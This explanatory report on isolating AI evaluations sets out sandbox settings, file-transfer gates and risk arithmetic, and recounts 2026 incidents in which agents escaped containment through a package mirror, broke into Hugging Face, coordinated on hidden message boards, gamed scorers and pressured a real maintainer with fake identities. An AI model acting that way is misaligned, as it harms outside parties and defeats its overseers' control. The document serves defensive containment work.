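Anthropic thinks Claude would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. That seems plausible but untested. Such an explanation takes little effort to write, so it is worth including as well as closing the connection. The harness can also wait until the probe confirms that there is no internet access before adding that statement to the prompt, so that the model never receives a false reason to treat real systems as simulated.

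### Settings for the 300 runs

The five people don't need the strictest isolation, because their tasks are ordinary programming, with no hacking and no need for a network. But the large model is still unknown, and it has a shell. They can use gVisor to run containers from the image they froze after debugging, on a rented server that holds nothing else.

| Part of the setup | What the team chooses |
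|---|---|
| Tools | One shell tool that sends commands to the sandbox; no web search and no tools on the provider's servers |
| Host | The frozen container image under gVisor, on a rented server with no other use |
| Harness | A second rented server, so that a model that escapes its container doesn't land beside the scorer and the model key |
| Account | A separate cloud account that can't log in to anything in development |
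| Sandbox network | None, with `network_mode: none` written in the settings file |
| Server networks | The sandbox server accepts connections only from the harness and starts none; the harness can contact only the sandbox server and the model |
| Model key | One key, kept on the harness server, with a 36-hour life and a $600 spending limit |
| Data and names | Invented data, neutral machine names, and addresses ending in `.test` |
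| Prompt | States that there is no network, names the folder to work in, and asks the model to stop if it meets anything outside the task |
| Probe | Tries a domain name, a fixed address, the metadata service and the harness server before every run |
| Record | Final settings, image hash and probe results, saved with each run's log |
| Clean-up | A new container for each run and a new sandbox server after every 60 runs |

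Most rented servers are virtual machines, so a model that escaped gVisor would be on an almost empty virtual machine without internet access. It could still interfere with other runs on that server, but replacing the server after each of the five passes through the 60 tasks would limit the damage to one pass. If the team later wanted to test hacking skills, it should give every run its own virtual machine. AISI offers a plugin for this and recommends it for high-risk tests.

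The team can set the key's limits from the size of the job. With ten runs at a time and an hour allowed for each, the 300 runs would take at most 30 hours, and a limit of $2 per run would come to $600. If the team hosts the large model itself, it doesn't need a provider's key, but it should put the model on a third server that accepts requests only from the harness, and cut that server's internet access once the weights have downloaded.

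The new setup differs from the laptops, so the team should test it before the large model runs. It can run the honest script for all 60 tasks under gVisor, where some software behaves differently and a task that worked on the laptops may fail. It should also turn the sandbox's network on once and confirm that the harness won't start, because a check that has never blocked a run might not be working.

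If each probe takes ten seconds, 300 probes add 50 minutes of machine time, or about five minutes of elapsed time when ten runs go at once. If a probe crashes or times out in an unexpected way, the harness should treat it as a failure and not start the run.

Monitoring is easier for this team than for Irregular, whose logs are full of attacks the models are supposed to attempt. Existing security tools flag much of that legitimate activity, which makes a real incident hard to spot. In a test about adding up prices, the model has no good reason to contact another machine. The firewall on the sandbox server should therefore send an alert whenever anything there tries to connect to the outside, and a person should read the log of that run.

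A blocked connection attempt may be harmless, such as a package installer looking for updates, so it needn't end the test. If a connection succeeds, the team should stop all 300 runs at once, including those that look normal, because every container uses the same settings. The team then cancels the model key, keeps the logs, finds out what the model reached and contacts whoever owns it. Before the model issues another command, the team repeats every probe on a rebuilt server.

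## What may pass between the two environments

The harness and the tasks have to move from the developers' laptops to the test servers before the large model can run, and the scores have to come back afterwards. These transfers could put a secret within the model's reach or bring something the model has changed onto a laptop. The team of five therefore has to decide what may cross in each direction and who checks it.

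### What has to cross

The team has to send the frozen harness and scorer, the 60 tasks, the container image and the settings file into the testing environment. It needs to get back the 300 scores and some way to learn from the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and everything its commands returned.

Some things should never cross:

- Credentials. If one key works in both environments, anyone who steals it in one can enter the other.
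- Writable storage, such as a shared drive. The model could alter a file that a developer opens later.
- Reused images. A container image saved after a run contains whatever the model installed or changed, so the team should build every new image on a laptop and send images only towards the test environment.
- Code that the large model wrote and nobody has read. On a laptop it would run with the developer's permissions, as if the model had issued the commands there.

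### Two rules from military computing

In the 1970s, the US military wanted people with different clearances to be able to use the same computer. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published the first results of the work that led to the best-known rules for this. The rules concern subjects, which are running programs that act for somebody, and objects, such as files. Each has a secrecy level *c*:

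- a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *c*(*s*) ≥ *c*(*o*);
- *s* may write to *o* only if *c*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*o*).

The reading rule is what most people expect of a clearance. The writing rule stops a program that has read a secret from copying it into a file that people with lower clearances can open.

These rules do nothing against sabotage, because a program with a low clearance may still write to a secret file and ruin it. Later in the decade, Kenneth Biba reversed them to protect integrity. In Biba's version, every subject and object has an integrity level *i*, which is higher the more people trust it and the more harm a bad change could do:

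- *s* may read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*);
- *s* may write to *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≥ *i*(*o*).

The writing rule stops an untrusted program from changing a trusted file. The reading rule stops a trusted program from using untrusted data or code, which could cause it to make harmful changes to trusted files.

The development environment ranks higher on both scales. It holds passwords, source code and the solutions to the tasks, and the team relies on what its developers write there. A file can move between the two environments in four ways:

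| Transfer | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment reads a development file | Forbids | Allows |
| Development writes a file into the test environment | Forbids | Allows |
| Development reads a test file | Allows | Forbids |
| The test environment writes a file into development | Allows | Forbids |

Together, the rules forbid all transfers between the two environments, so a team that wants to test anything needs an exception in each direction. The table suggests what to check for in each case. Secrecy is the only reason to block files from entering the test environment, so whoever checks them should look for secrets. Files coming out are blocked only to protect integrity, so that check should look for anything that could run on a laptop or mislead a developer.

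Commercial computing has long allowed controlled exceptions. In *Lipner's Model*, Young describes how Steve Lipner combined both sets of rules for businesses. Programmers work on a separate system, possibly with invented data, and can move a program to the live system only through a process that the business controls and audits.

Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that the rules don't cover covert channels, which are ways of passing information through something not intended for communication. For example, the large model could encode a message by making some runs last longer than others. This matters little for the team, because a covert channel needs a receiver that can decode the message, and nothing on the laptops checks for such messages.

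### The gate into the test environment

The team sends everything the test needs in one package, which a script builds from a written list of files. This is safer than copying the whole project folder and removing the secrets, because any secret that somebody missed would go to the test server. If somebody forgets to list a file, it stays on the laptop. The package also leaves out the project's version history, which may still contain a key that a developer has since deleted.

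A scanner then searches the package for keys and passwords. A second developer reads the list of files and every change since the last package, looking for real names, internal addresses and anything else the large model does not need. The developer records the package's hash, and the harness server rejects any package whose hash does not match.

The honest scripts solve all 60 tasks, so after running them under gVisor, the team should delete them and rebuild both servers before the large model starts. The scorer needs its clean copies of the checks throughout the test, so these stay on the harness server. The harness uses them only after the model has stopped.

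A developer starts the transfer from a laptop, using an account that can only add files to one folder on the harness server. The test environment therefore needs no credential for the development environment and no route back to it. If there are three rounds of trial runs, each followed by a repair, the team will send four packages, and checking them at half an hour each will take two hours.

### The gate back to development

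The scores return as a plain text table with 300 rows in a fixed order. Each row gives the task, the attempt, a score of 0 or 1, and one of six reasons why the run ended. A developer fetches the file, and a short program on the laptop rejects the entire table if it has an extra row or a value that isn't permitted.

This strict format allows only 12 combinations of score and reason per row, so even a model that had taken over the scorer could send at most about 134 bytes in the 300 rows, which is hardly enough for a useful attack. The model could still send false scores, so a developer should compare perhaps 20 of the scores with their transcripts, including the most surprising ones.

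Transcripts are much harder to check. Three hundred transcripts of 200 kilobytes each would total 60 megabytes, more than 400,000 times as much as the model could send through the table, and most of that would be text the model wrote or chose to display. The team can leave the transcripts in the test environment and read them there through a remote screen. The shared clipboard should be off so that a developer can't paste a password in or a command out without thinking. As after the trial runs, a developer brings back only a description of any fault.

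The small model may not summarise the transcripts on a laptop, because it is approved only for tasks that the team wrote, and a transcript may contain instructions from the large model. An AI coding assistant that can read the team's source code would be a worse choice. If the team wants automatic summaries, it can run the summarising model in the test environment, without tools, and treat the summaries with the same suspicion as the transcripts.

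Biba also described two looser policies. In the "ring" policy, a trusted subject may read untrusted material but is responsible for checking it before acting on it. This fairly describes a developer reading a transcript. In the "low-water mark" policy, a subject that reads something less trusted drops to that level and can recover only by starting afresh. So if a developer accidentally opens a folder of raw output on a laptop, the team should treat the laptop as part of the test environment until someone wipes it.

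The large model's 300 attempted repairs can stay where they are, since the scorer has already run them. If one contains a clever idea, a developer can write a new version on the laptop and send it through the team's usual review. Rewriting it is slower than copying the file, but a reviewer can easily miss a subtle flaw in the model's code.

### Services that both environments can reach

The gates achieve little if files can go around them through a shared service, such as a login server or a package mirror. An environment can reach whatever its permitted services can reach. Suppose the sandbox can contact only a package mirror, which downloads packages from the internet, checks passwords with a login server and sends its logs to a storage system. Anyone who took control of the mirror could try all three of those connections.

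*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses this problem for programs on one computer. The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it to call any other program. Under Lampson's rule, any program it does call must be either trusted or confined too. A mirror with internet access isn't confined, so the team would have to trust it to resist every kind of misuse. That trust is hard to justify for a large piece of software from an outside company, especially when the model under test may be good at finding flaws.

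Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between calls. A mirror that lets its users store files breaks this requirement for every run that uses it, because one run can leave a file that another can read. Using a new container for each run doesn't help, since the file is on the mirror.

The team can avoid a package mirror because its frozen image contains every package the tasks need. The separate cloud account keeps the test servers away from development's logins. The firewall's alerts must reach the developers, but each alert can be a fixed sentence with a run number, so that the model can't write any part of the message.

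### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face in July 2026 through a shared package mirror. OpenAI had closed the direct connection to the internet but deliberately allowed the one to the mirror. In the misconfigured tests at Irregular, by contrast, the internet connection was open by mistake.

#### The intended isolation

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, its research environment gave each training or evaluation run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Some runs had limited web access through a central service, and others had none. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the environment for this evaluation "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages through an internal proxy.

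That proxy was Artifactory, a package mirror made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that it had internet access so that it could download packages. Training and evaluation runs both relied on it, and many used the same credential, which let them store files there as well as fetch them. The mirror therefore connected each run to the internet and to the other runs.

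#### Two months of warnings

In May, an agent (a model working through a harness) couldn't get a file it needed for a training task, so it left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own, and the mirror became a message board for runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. OpenAI found that the agents didn't need a security flaw to do this, because the shared credential already allowed it. By May 26, agents had also used the mirror to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

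On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the mirror during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use security flaws. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

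The alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and was probably the best chance to prevent what followed. The responders had correctly identified the mirror's role, but they seem to have lacked a rule that a run must stop once a model has crossed a boundary, whatever the model appears to be trying to do.

The activity continued until it crashed the mirror on July 4. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the mirror. It took the mirror offline, rebuilt it, and blocked the flaw the agents had used. New runs no longer received the shared credential. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, with the mirror still connected to both the runs and the internet. Early on July 8, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw in the mirror, and later that day they had a new message board.

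#### What the agents reached

On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the mirror instead. The sandbox's host boundary failed in this run, but agents got out because of a failure in the network boundary, at the mirror.

The agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between July 11 and 13, they:

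- ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine;
- gained administrator-level access to a cluster;
- copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data;
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, internal network and messaging system.

An internal research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, also took part. OpenAI found that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on July 19 and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

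Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day. Most of the details come from OpenAI, although CrowdStrike, a security company, helped it check the main findings.

Two smaller episodes show why reused images and writable storage shouldn't cross between the environments. OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted container image in the mirror with one of their own under the same name. It found no evidence that any run had used the false image. The team of five would be safe from this swap because its harness checks the image's hash rather than its name.

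In the other episode, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the mirror, and used them to regain administrator control on July 19. They did not need the earlier agents' containers, because what those agents had learned was still in the mirror.

OpenAI describes the mirror as a service for training and evaluation and doesn't mention developers using it. If a team's laptops installed packages from the same mirror as its test runs, a model that controlled the mirror could put its own code on those laptops without going through any gate.

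### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required every run in the affected environment to use a small virtual machine. It cut off all outgoing connections at first, and later removed the mirror from that environment entirely. It also paused some training. The longer-term measures in the August report deal with several separate weaknesses:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
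| The mirror gave runs a route to the internet | High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another system, though they may use a store of saved web content where their work requires it; other outgoing connections go only to approved destinations |
| Agents could open new network routes from systems they had taken over | Separate firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop runs and services from changing their own |
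| Agents took control of machines beneath their sandboxes | High-risk code must run in sandboxes built on virtual machines, with one layer of network limits around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster |
| Supporting services had weaker protection than the sandbox | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing these services |
| The June 27 alert didn't stop the run | Severe alerts call staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

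The ban on reaching the internet through another system matters most, and it is close to Lampson's rule from 1973. The two layers of network limits also make sense, because an agent that takes over its sandbox's host could switch off any limit enforced there. But the store of web content is a shared service, so it will be much safer than the old mirror only if agents can't write to it or make it fetch new pages. The August report mentions fetching live pages only for runs outside the high-risk group, and only case by case.

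OpenAI is also extending isolation to software that "could be compromised while processing model outputs." The team's return gate protects against the same danger on a much smaller scale.

Another change is automatic monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. The 30-minute rule may be more valuable, since in June the response failed even though the monitoring worked. Many of the changes were still under way in August, so the report is better evidence of OpenAI's plans than of how well the changes work.

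### A failure of alignment as well as security

OpenAI concluded that both its security and the models' alignment had failed. A flaw in the mirror explains how agents could get out, but not why so many of them tried. OpenAI identified four patterns in their behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

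The impossible tasks seem to have been especially important. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Training had made matters worse because it sometimes rewarded the research model for probing the systems around a broken task to get past it.

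The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most had already found the hidden text that counted as the answer. They had read a public description of the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had found the text, but OpenAI's own scorer didn't check this.

One agent paused, noting that an attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others read the board and refused to take part, but a single agent that continues is enough to cause a break-in.

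The team of five can at least avoid giving the large model the same reasons to misbehave. The team's honest scripts prove that all 60 tasks have a solution. The team can also tell the model in the prompt that it may stop and report a broken task, and a developer can then check the report before counting the run as a failure.

Instructions can make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) that its customers' models receive, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. But if one run in ten would otherwise include an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in a thousand, and the team's 300 runs would have about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one.

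## How much separation lowers the risk

The team of five can roughly estimate how much its whole arrangement lowers the risk with the same arithmetic that gave a 26 per cent chance of an attack in 300 runs. Separation makes a compromise less likely because the unknown model makes fewer runs and can reach less in each one. It also reduces the damage from a compromise because the machine the model runs on holds less of value.

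### The formula and five invented cases

If *p* is now the chance that a single run leads to a compromise, the chance that *n* runs all end safely is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, provided that no run affects another. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

When the risk is small, this is close to *n* × *p*, so halving the number of runs roughly halves the risk. Nobody has measured *p* for tasks like the team's, so every rate in the table is invented. The unknown model is assumed to cause a compromise in 0.1 per cent of runs in an open environment, meaning a laptop with internet access, a developer's keys and no sandbox.

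| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown model makes all 2,300 runs in an open environment | 1 − 0.999<sup>2,300</sup> | 90% |
| A harmless model makes 2,000 of the runs, and the unknown model makes 300 in an open environment | 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup> | 26% |
| The 300 runs move to a sandbox that stops 99 of every 100 attempts | 1 − 0.99999<sup>300</sup> | 0.3% |
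| The same, with a 2% chance that the whole sandbox is misconfigured and stops nothing | 0.02 × 26% + 0.98 × 0.3% | 0.8% |
| The development model is itself unsafe, with *p* = 0.01% | 1 − 0.9999<sup>2,000</sup> | 18% from its 2,000 open runs alone |

Changing the model for the debugging runs lowers the risk from 90 to 26 per cent without any security software. (The table leaves out the large model's 30 trial runs; including them would raise the 26 per cent to 28.) The sandbox then lowers the risk much further.

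Debugging with the small model lets the team find most of the faults in the harness, which applies the sandbox's limits, before the large model can exploit them. Doing all 2,300 runs with the large model inside the sandbox would carry a risk of only 2.3 per cent if the sandbox always worked as designed. But the harness is still faulty during debugging, and if there were a 20 per cent chance that some fault left the sandbox open throughout, the risk would be about 20 per cent.

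### Faults that affect every run

In the fourth row, misconfiguration contributes about 0.5 percentage points of the risk and single escapes contribute 0.3, so a stronger sandbox would help the team less than a check for misconfiguration. A sandbox that stopped 999 of every 1,000 escape attempts would lower the total risk from 0.81 to 0.55 per cent, and halving the chance of misconfiguration would lower it to 0.56 per cent. A probe that took about ten seconds and caught nine in ten misconfigurations before the runs began would lower it to 0.35 per cent.

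A long series of runs without a compromise is a poor substitute for the probe. Even if the sandbox were completely open, a model with a *p* of 0.1 per cent would have a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a compromise. A team that initially put the chance of misconfiguration at 2 per cent should still put it at about 1.5 per cent after 300 such runs. All the runs used the same settings, so together they are one weak test of those settings.

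### Trust in the wrong model

The unsafe development model in the last row is a tenth as dangerous per run as the unknown model, but it carries over twenty times the risk of the whole test environment because it makes nearly seven times as many runs and is not isolated from the laptop.

The team would probably not notice its mistake beforehand. A model with this rate has a 97 per cent chance of passing the 300 observed runs the team requires for approval. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.01 per cent, the team would need about 30,000 clean runs, 15 times as many as it needs for debugging.

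Restricting the development side takes much less effort. Even a weak container that stopped nine of every ten attempts would reduce the 18 per cent to 2. This is a good reason to run the small model's commands in an ordinary container on the laptops, even though the team has already approved the model. Such a container would be far too weak for the large model, but it helps a lot here because the development side starts with no limits.

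### What a compromise costs

The formula treats losing a laptop full of passwords and losing an empty server as the same event. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team needs 30 working days to recover from the first and half a day to recover from the second. At a risk of 26 per cent, the expected loss is about eight working days for the laptop and about one hour for the server.

Programmers who run strangers' code have long relied on this difference. Julia Evans, quoted on Willison's blog (2023), describes her approach as 20% sandboxing and 80% making the machine a poor target. Her service stops each program after one second and gives it no network access. It runs on a machine with a very small processor and no sensitive data.

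Part of her reasoning doesn't apply well to AI models. Human attackers pick targets partly by value, so an empty machine may discourage them. A model under test may attack whatever keeps it from a good score, even a machine that is worthless to anyone else. An empty server limits the team's own losses but doesn't protect other people if the model can reach them over the network.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

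The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) gives some of the clearest counts of how often models act outside their task. It covers a single evaluation that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. Seven models made 122 runs in total. The testers had switched on internet access so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

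In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but the testers had chosen not to have a network boundary.

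| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

News accounts seem to disagree about the split because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* counts actions (17 and 2), while Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) counts runs. Both are right, but the formula uses runs. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give 16 per cent, almost twice the true share.

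The samples are small. If the runs were independent, the results would fit a true rate of anywhere from 10 to 36 per cent for Mythos 5, and from 0.07 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol range only just includes the invented 0.1 per cent. At Mythos 5's observed rate, ten runs would be enough for a 90 per cent chance of at least one unsanctioned action, compared with 2,300 runs in the invented example.

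The team shouldn't use 21 per cent directly in its own calculation, though. The figure counts unsanctioned actions whether or not they succeeded, and the serious attempts failed, so the rate of actual compromise was much lower. The tasks were also about hacking, and some were harder than intended. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within its permitted scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks encourage unsanctioned actions, but some agents took them even when they had all the instructions they needed.

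#### Why Anthropic's rate is so much lower

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about 0.004 per cent, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The institute's overall rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, but that rate also includes failed attacks, fake accounts and messages to real people.

The models also had different opportunities to reach real targets. All of the institute's runs had open internet access, while most of Anthropic's security evaluations use environments without it. A run without access adds to the total but hardly tests how the model behaves towards real targets. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were online and applying one definition of an incident to both sets. The mix of models would also have to match, since Mythos 5 accounted for over a third of the institute's runs and nearly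 all of its incidents.

Anthropic's count is probably a minimum, too, since its July review missed a case Anthropic found in August. The institute had far fewer transcripts to check, and its staff combined an automatic scan of them all with expert reading.

### How much the rate varies between models

A later study from the institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models under the same conditions. It used 100 simulated security challenges in which another model invented the results of every command, so no action had any effect outside the simulation. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the task.

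The last two columns below apply the formula to each measured rate.

| Model | Share of simulated runs with an attempt | At least one attempt in 10 runs | At least one attempt in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 57% | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 52% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
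| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 3% | About 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | None seen | Unknown | Unknown |

Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 make attempts at rates that differ by a factor of about 200, so a team can't assume that a new version of a model has the same *p* as an earlier one. Ten trial runs wouldn't tell the team much about a model like Mythos 5.1 either, because it would probably make no attempt in those ten and then make one in the next 300.

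These rates may be too high or too low. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test and may have behaved better as a result. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 made no attempts, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so its rate might well rise if the attack were easier.

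Instructions also change *p*. In a separate experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original incident from an edited summary of its early stages, again with simulated tools. Even after 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. Adding a further section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs out of 25. At that rate of 12 per cent, at least one attack would still be almost certain over 300 runs.

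In the same experiment, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. So a team that approved a development model because it gave sensible answers about security could easily end up in the situation described in the last row of the first table.

### When runs affect each other

The formula assumes that one run has no effect on the next. The institute's runs broke this assumption, even though each agent worked in a virtual machine. According to iTnews, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that agents in other runs could use them, and later left instructions for working together. Later agents found and used what it had left. The testers could start each run with a new virtual machine, but they couldn't reset GitHub. OpenAI's agents had worked together in a similar way through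 the company's package mirror.

Sharing of this kind can make the formula greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose the team's first 50 runs each have a *p* of 0.1 per cent, but one of them leaves behind something that raises *p* to 1 per cent for the other 250. The chance of at least one compromise is then 92 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if *p* had stayed at 0.1 per cent. Sharing also makes the institute's results harder to interpret. The 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity, so the ten runs are weaker evidence about the general rate than ten unrelated runs would be.

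A shared fault has a different effect. Suppose the sandbox normally works perfectly, but has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that raises *p* to 10 per cent in every run. Over 300 runs, there is a 99 per cent chance of no compromises and a 1 per cent chance of about 30. The average rate per run is still 0.1 per cent, so the formula gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one compromise. It greatly overstates how often the team will have trouble and understates how bad that trouble will be.

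This difference explains part of the argument over Irregular's claim that its customers' disclosures were not materially separate incidents because they had the same underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Irregular's way of counting has some merit for estimating how often environments fail. But Woodward's is right for measuring harm, because each organisation that a model broke into suffered its own loss.

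Teams can reduce both kinds of dependence by removing any place where one run can leave something for another, and by rebuilding and probing the environment between batches of runs. The team of five replaces its sandbox server after every 60 runs, so a fault that develops in one server need not affect all 300 runs. Replacing the server doesn't help if the fault is in the settings file used to build every server.

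### How much isolation is enough

Some security specialists think that models that can hack should run only on disconnected machines. After the Hugging Face break-in, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said in IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that the right environment for such a test is "completely air-gapped away from the internet." InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports on a more flexible proposal, an open letter from October 2026 whose 499 signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want disconnection to be the default at first for models with hacking abilities, and they want the permissions of models that stay connected to reflect how poorly anyone can predict the models' behaviour.

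Others blame careless configuration. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder argues that the Hugging Face incident would have unfolded very differently in a properly configured sandbox. Coder sells software for running development environments, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The article also describes a useful scale for the strength of a limit, from 0 to 4. At level 1, the program inside can ignore the limit. At level 2, it can't, but an operator could still change the setting. At level 3, the kernel enforces the limit and nobody can undo it once it is in place.

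The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a rule requiring disconnection only works if someone disconnects the environment properly. Anthropic believed that Irregular's environment was offline, so such a rule would have changed nothing unless someone had checked. But a machine with no network cable or wireless hardware is much harder to connect by accident than one kept offline only by a software setting. Physical disconnection therefore mainly lowers the 2 per cent chance of misconfiguration in the first table.

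Whether the extra protection is worthwhile depends on *p*. Suppose a model attempted an attack in 21 per cent of its runs, as Mythos 5 did at the institute, and a sandbox stopped 99 of every 100 attempts. Over 300 runs, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one attempt got through. To bring this below 1 per cent, the sandbox would have to stop all but about one in 6,200 attempts, and a team would need to see over 18,000 attempts without a failure to confirm that it did. These figures are only a rough guide, since the institute's agents attacked people they could already reach and might have behaved differently with the network closed. But they support the signatories' default of physical disconnection for hacking tests, which doesn't rely on a success rate that no team can realistically measure.

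The main argument against complete disconnection is Irregular's, that a test without the internet can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal to widen access in stages:

1. Testers start with simulated networks, copies of real services and invented targets.
2. They then allow a list of approved destinations and add decoy data.
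3. They allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a person approving sensitive actions.

US government agencies have taken a similar middle position. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, their guidance from October 16, 2026 recommends keeping a strict list of approved destinations and sending all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. It also recommends using single-use machines where possible and checking that every layer of containment works before restarting the agents after an incident.

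The institute's experience suggests that testers can do without the open internet more often than they assumed. It had allowed access so that agents could download tools, but testers could have copied those tools into the environment beforehand. Willison (2026) was surprised that the agents had no network sandboxing, and thought it entirely predictable that they would attack real targets in those conditions. The later simulations reproduced this kind of attack without endangering anyone, but GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret because it was aware of the simulation.

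UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It acknowledged that the old policy had once seemed an acceptable risk, and that it had not reconsidered the policy quickly enough as models improved.

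The team of five has an easier decision, because its tasks don't need the internet and give the model little reason to attack anything. Its chosen container, with no network and a probe before every run, is reasonable protection for the 300 runs. If the team later wrote hacking tasks for the same model, *p* could be hundreds of times higher, and the team would have to reconsider how to isolate the runs.

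## AI coding agents and training runs, which fit neither environment

The team of five writes its own harness and uses its small model only to attempt tasks. Large AI companies no longer divide the work this way. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The models writing this code are far too capable to count as known-safe, and they work among the source code that separation is supposed to protect.

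AI coding agents can have access to much more than source code. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days of work. A 3-billion-parameter model probably wouldn't have helped, and a strong model in a sealed test environment couldn't have reached the jobs.

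### Developing with an older model

A company can keep its newest models out of development and give staff an older model with a long record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some support for this. Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but a newer model, trained to work alone for very long periods, often kept looking for a way around the limit.

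Using an older model sacrifices more capability when models are improving quickly. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the newest model can handle tasks almost three times as long as a model from six months earlier. Anthropic also reports that, in its own staff's coding sessions, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. These success rates are approximate, because another Claude model judged the sessions and the mix of work changed over time. The gap between older and newer models is probably smaller on routine tasks, for which an older model may be good enough.

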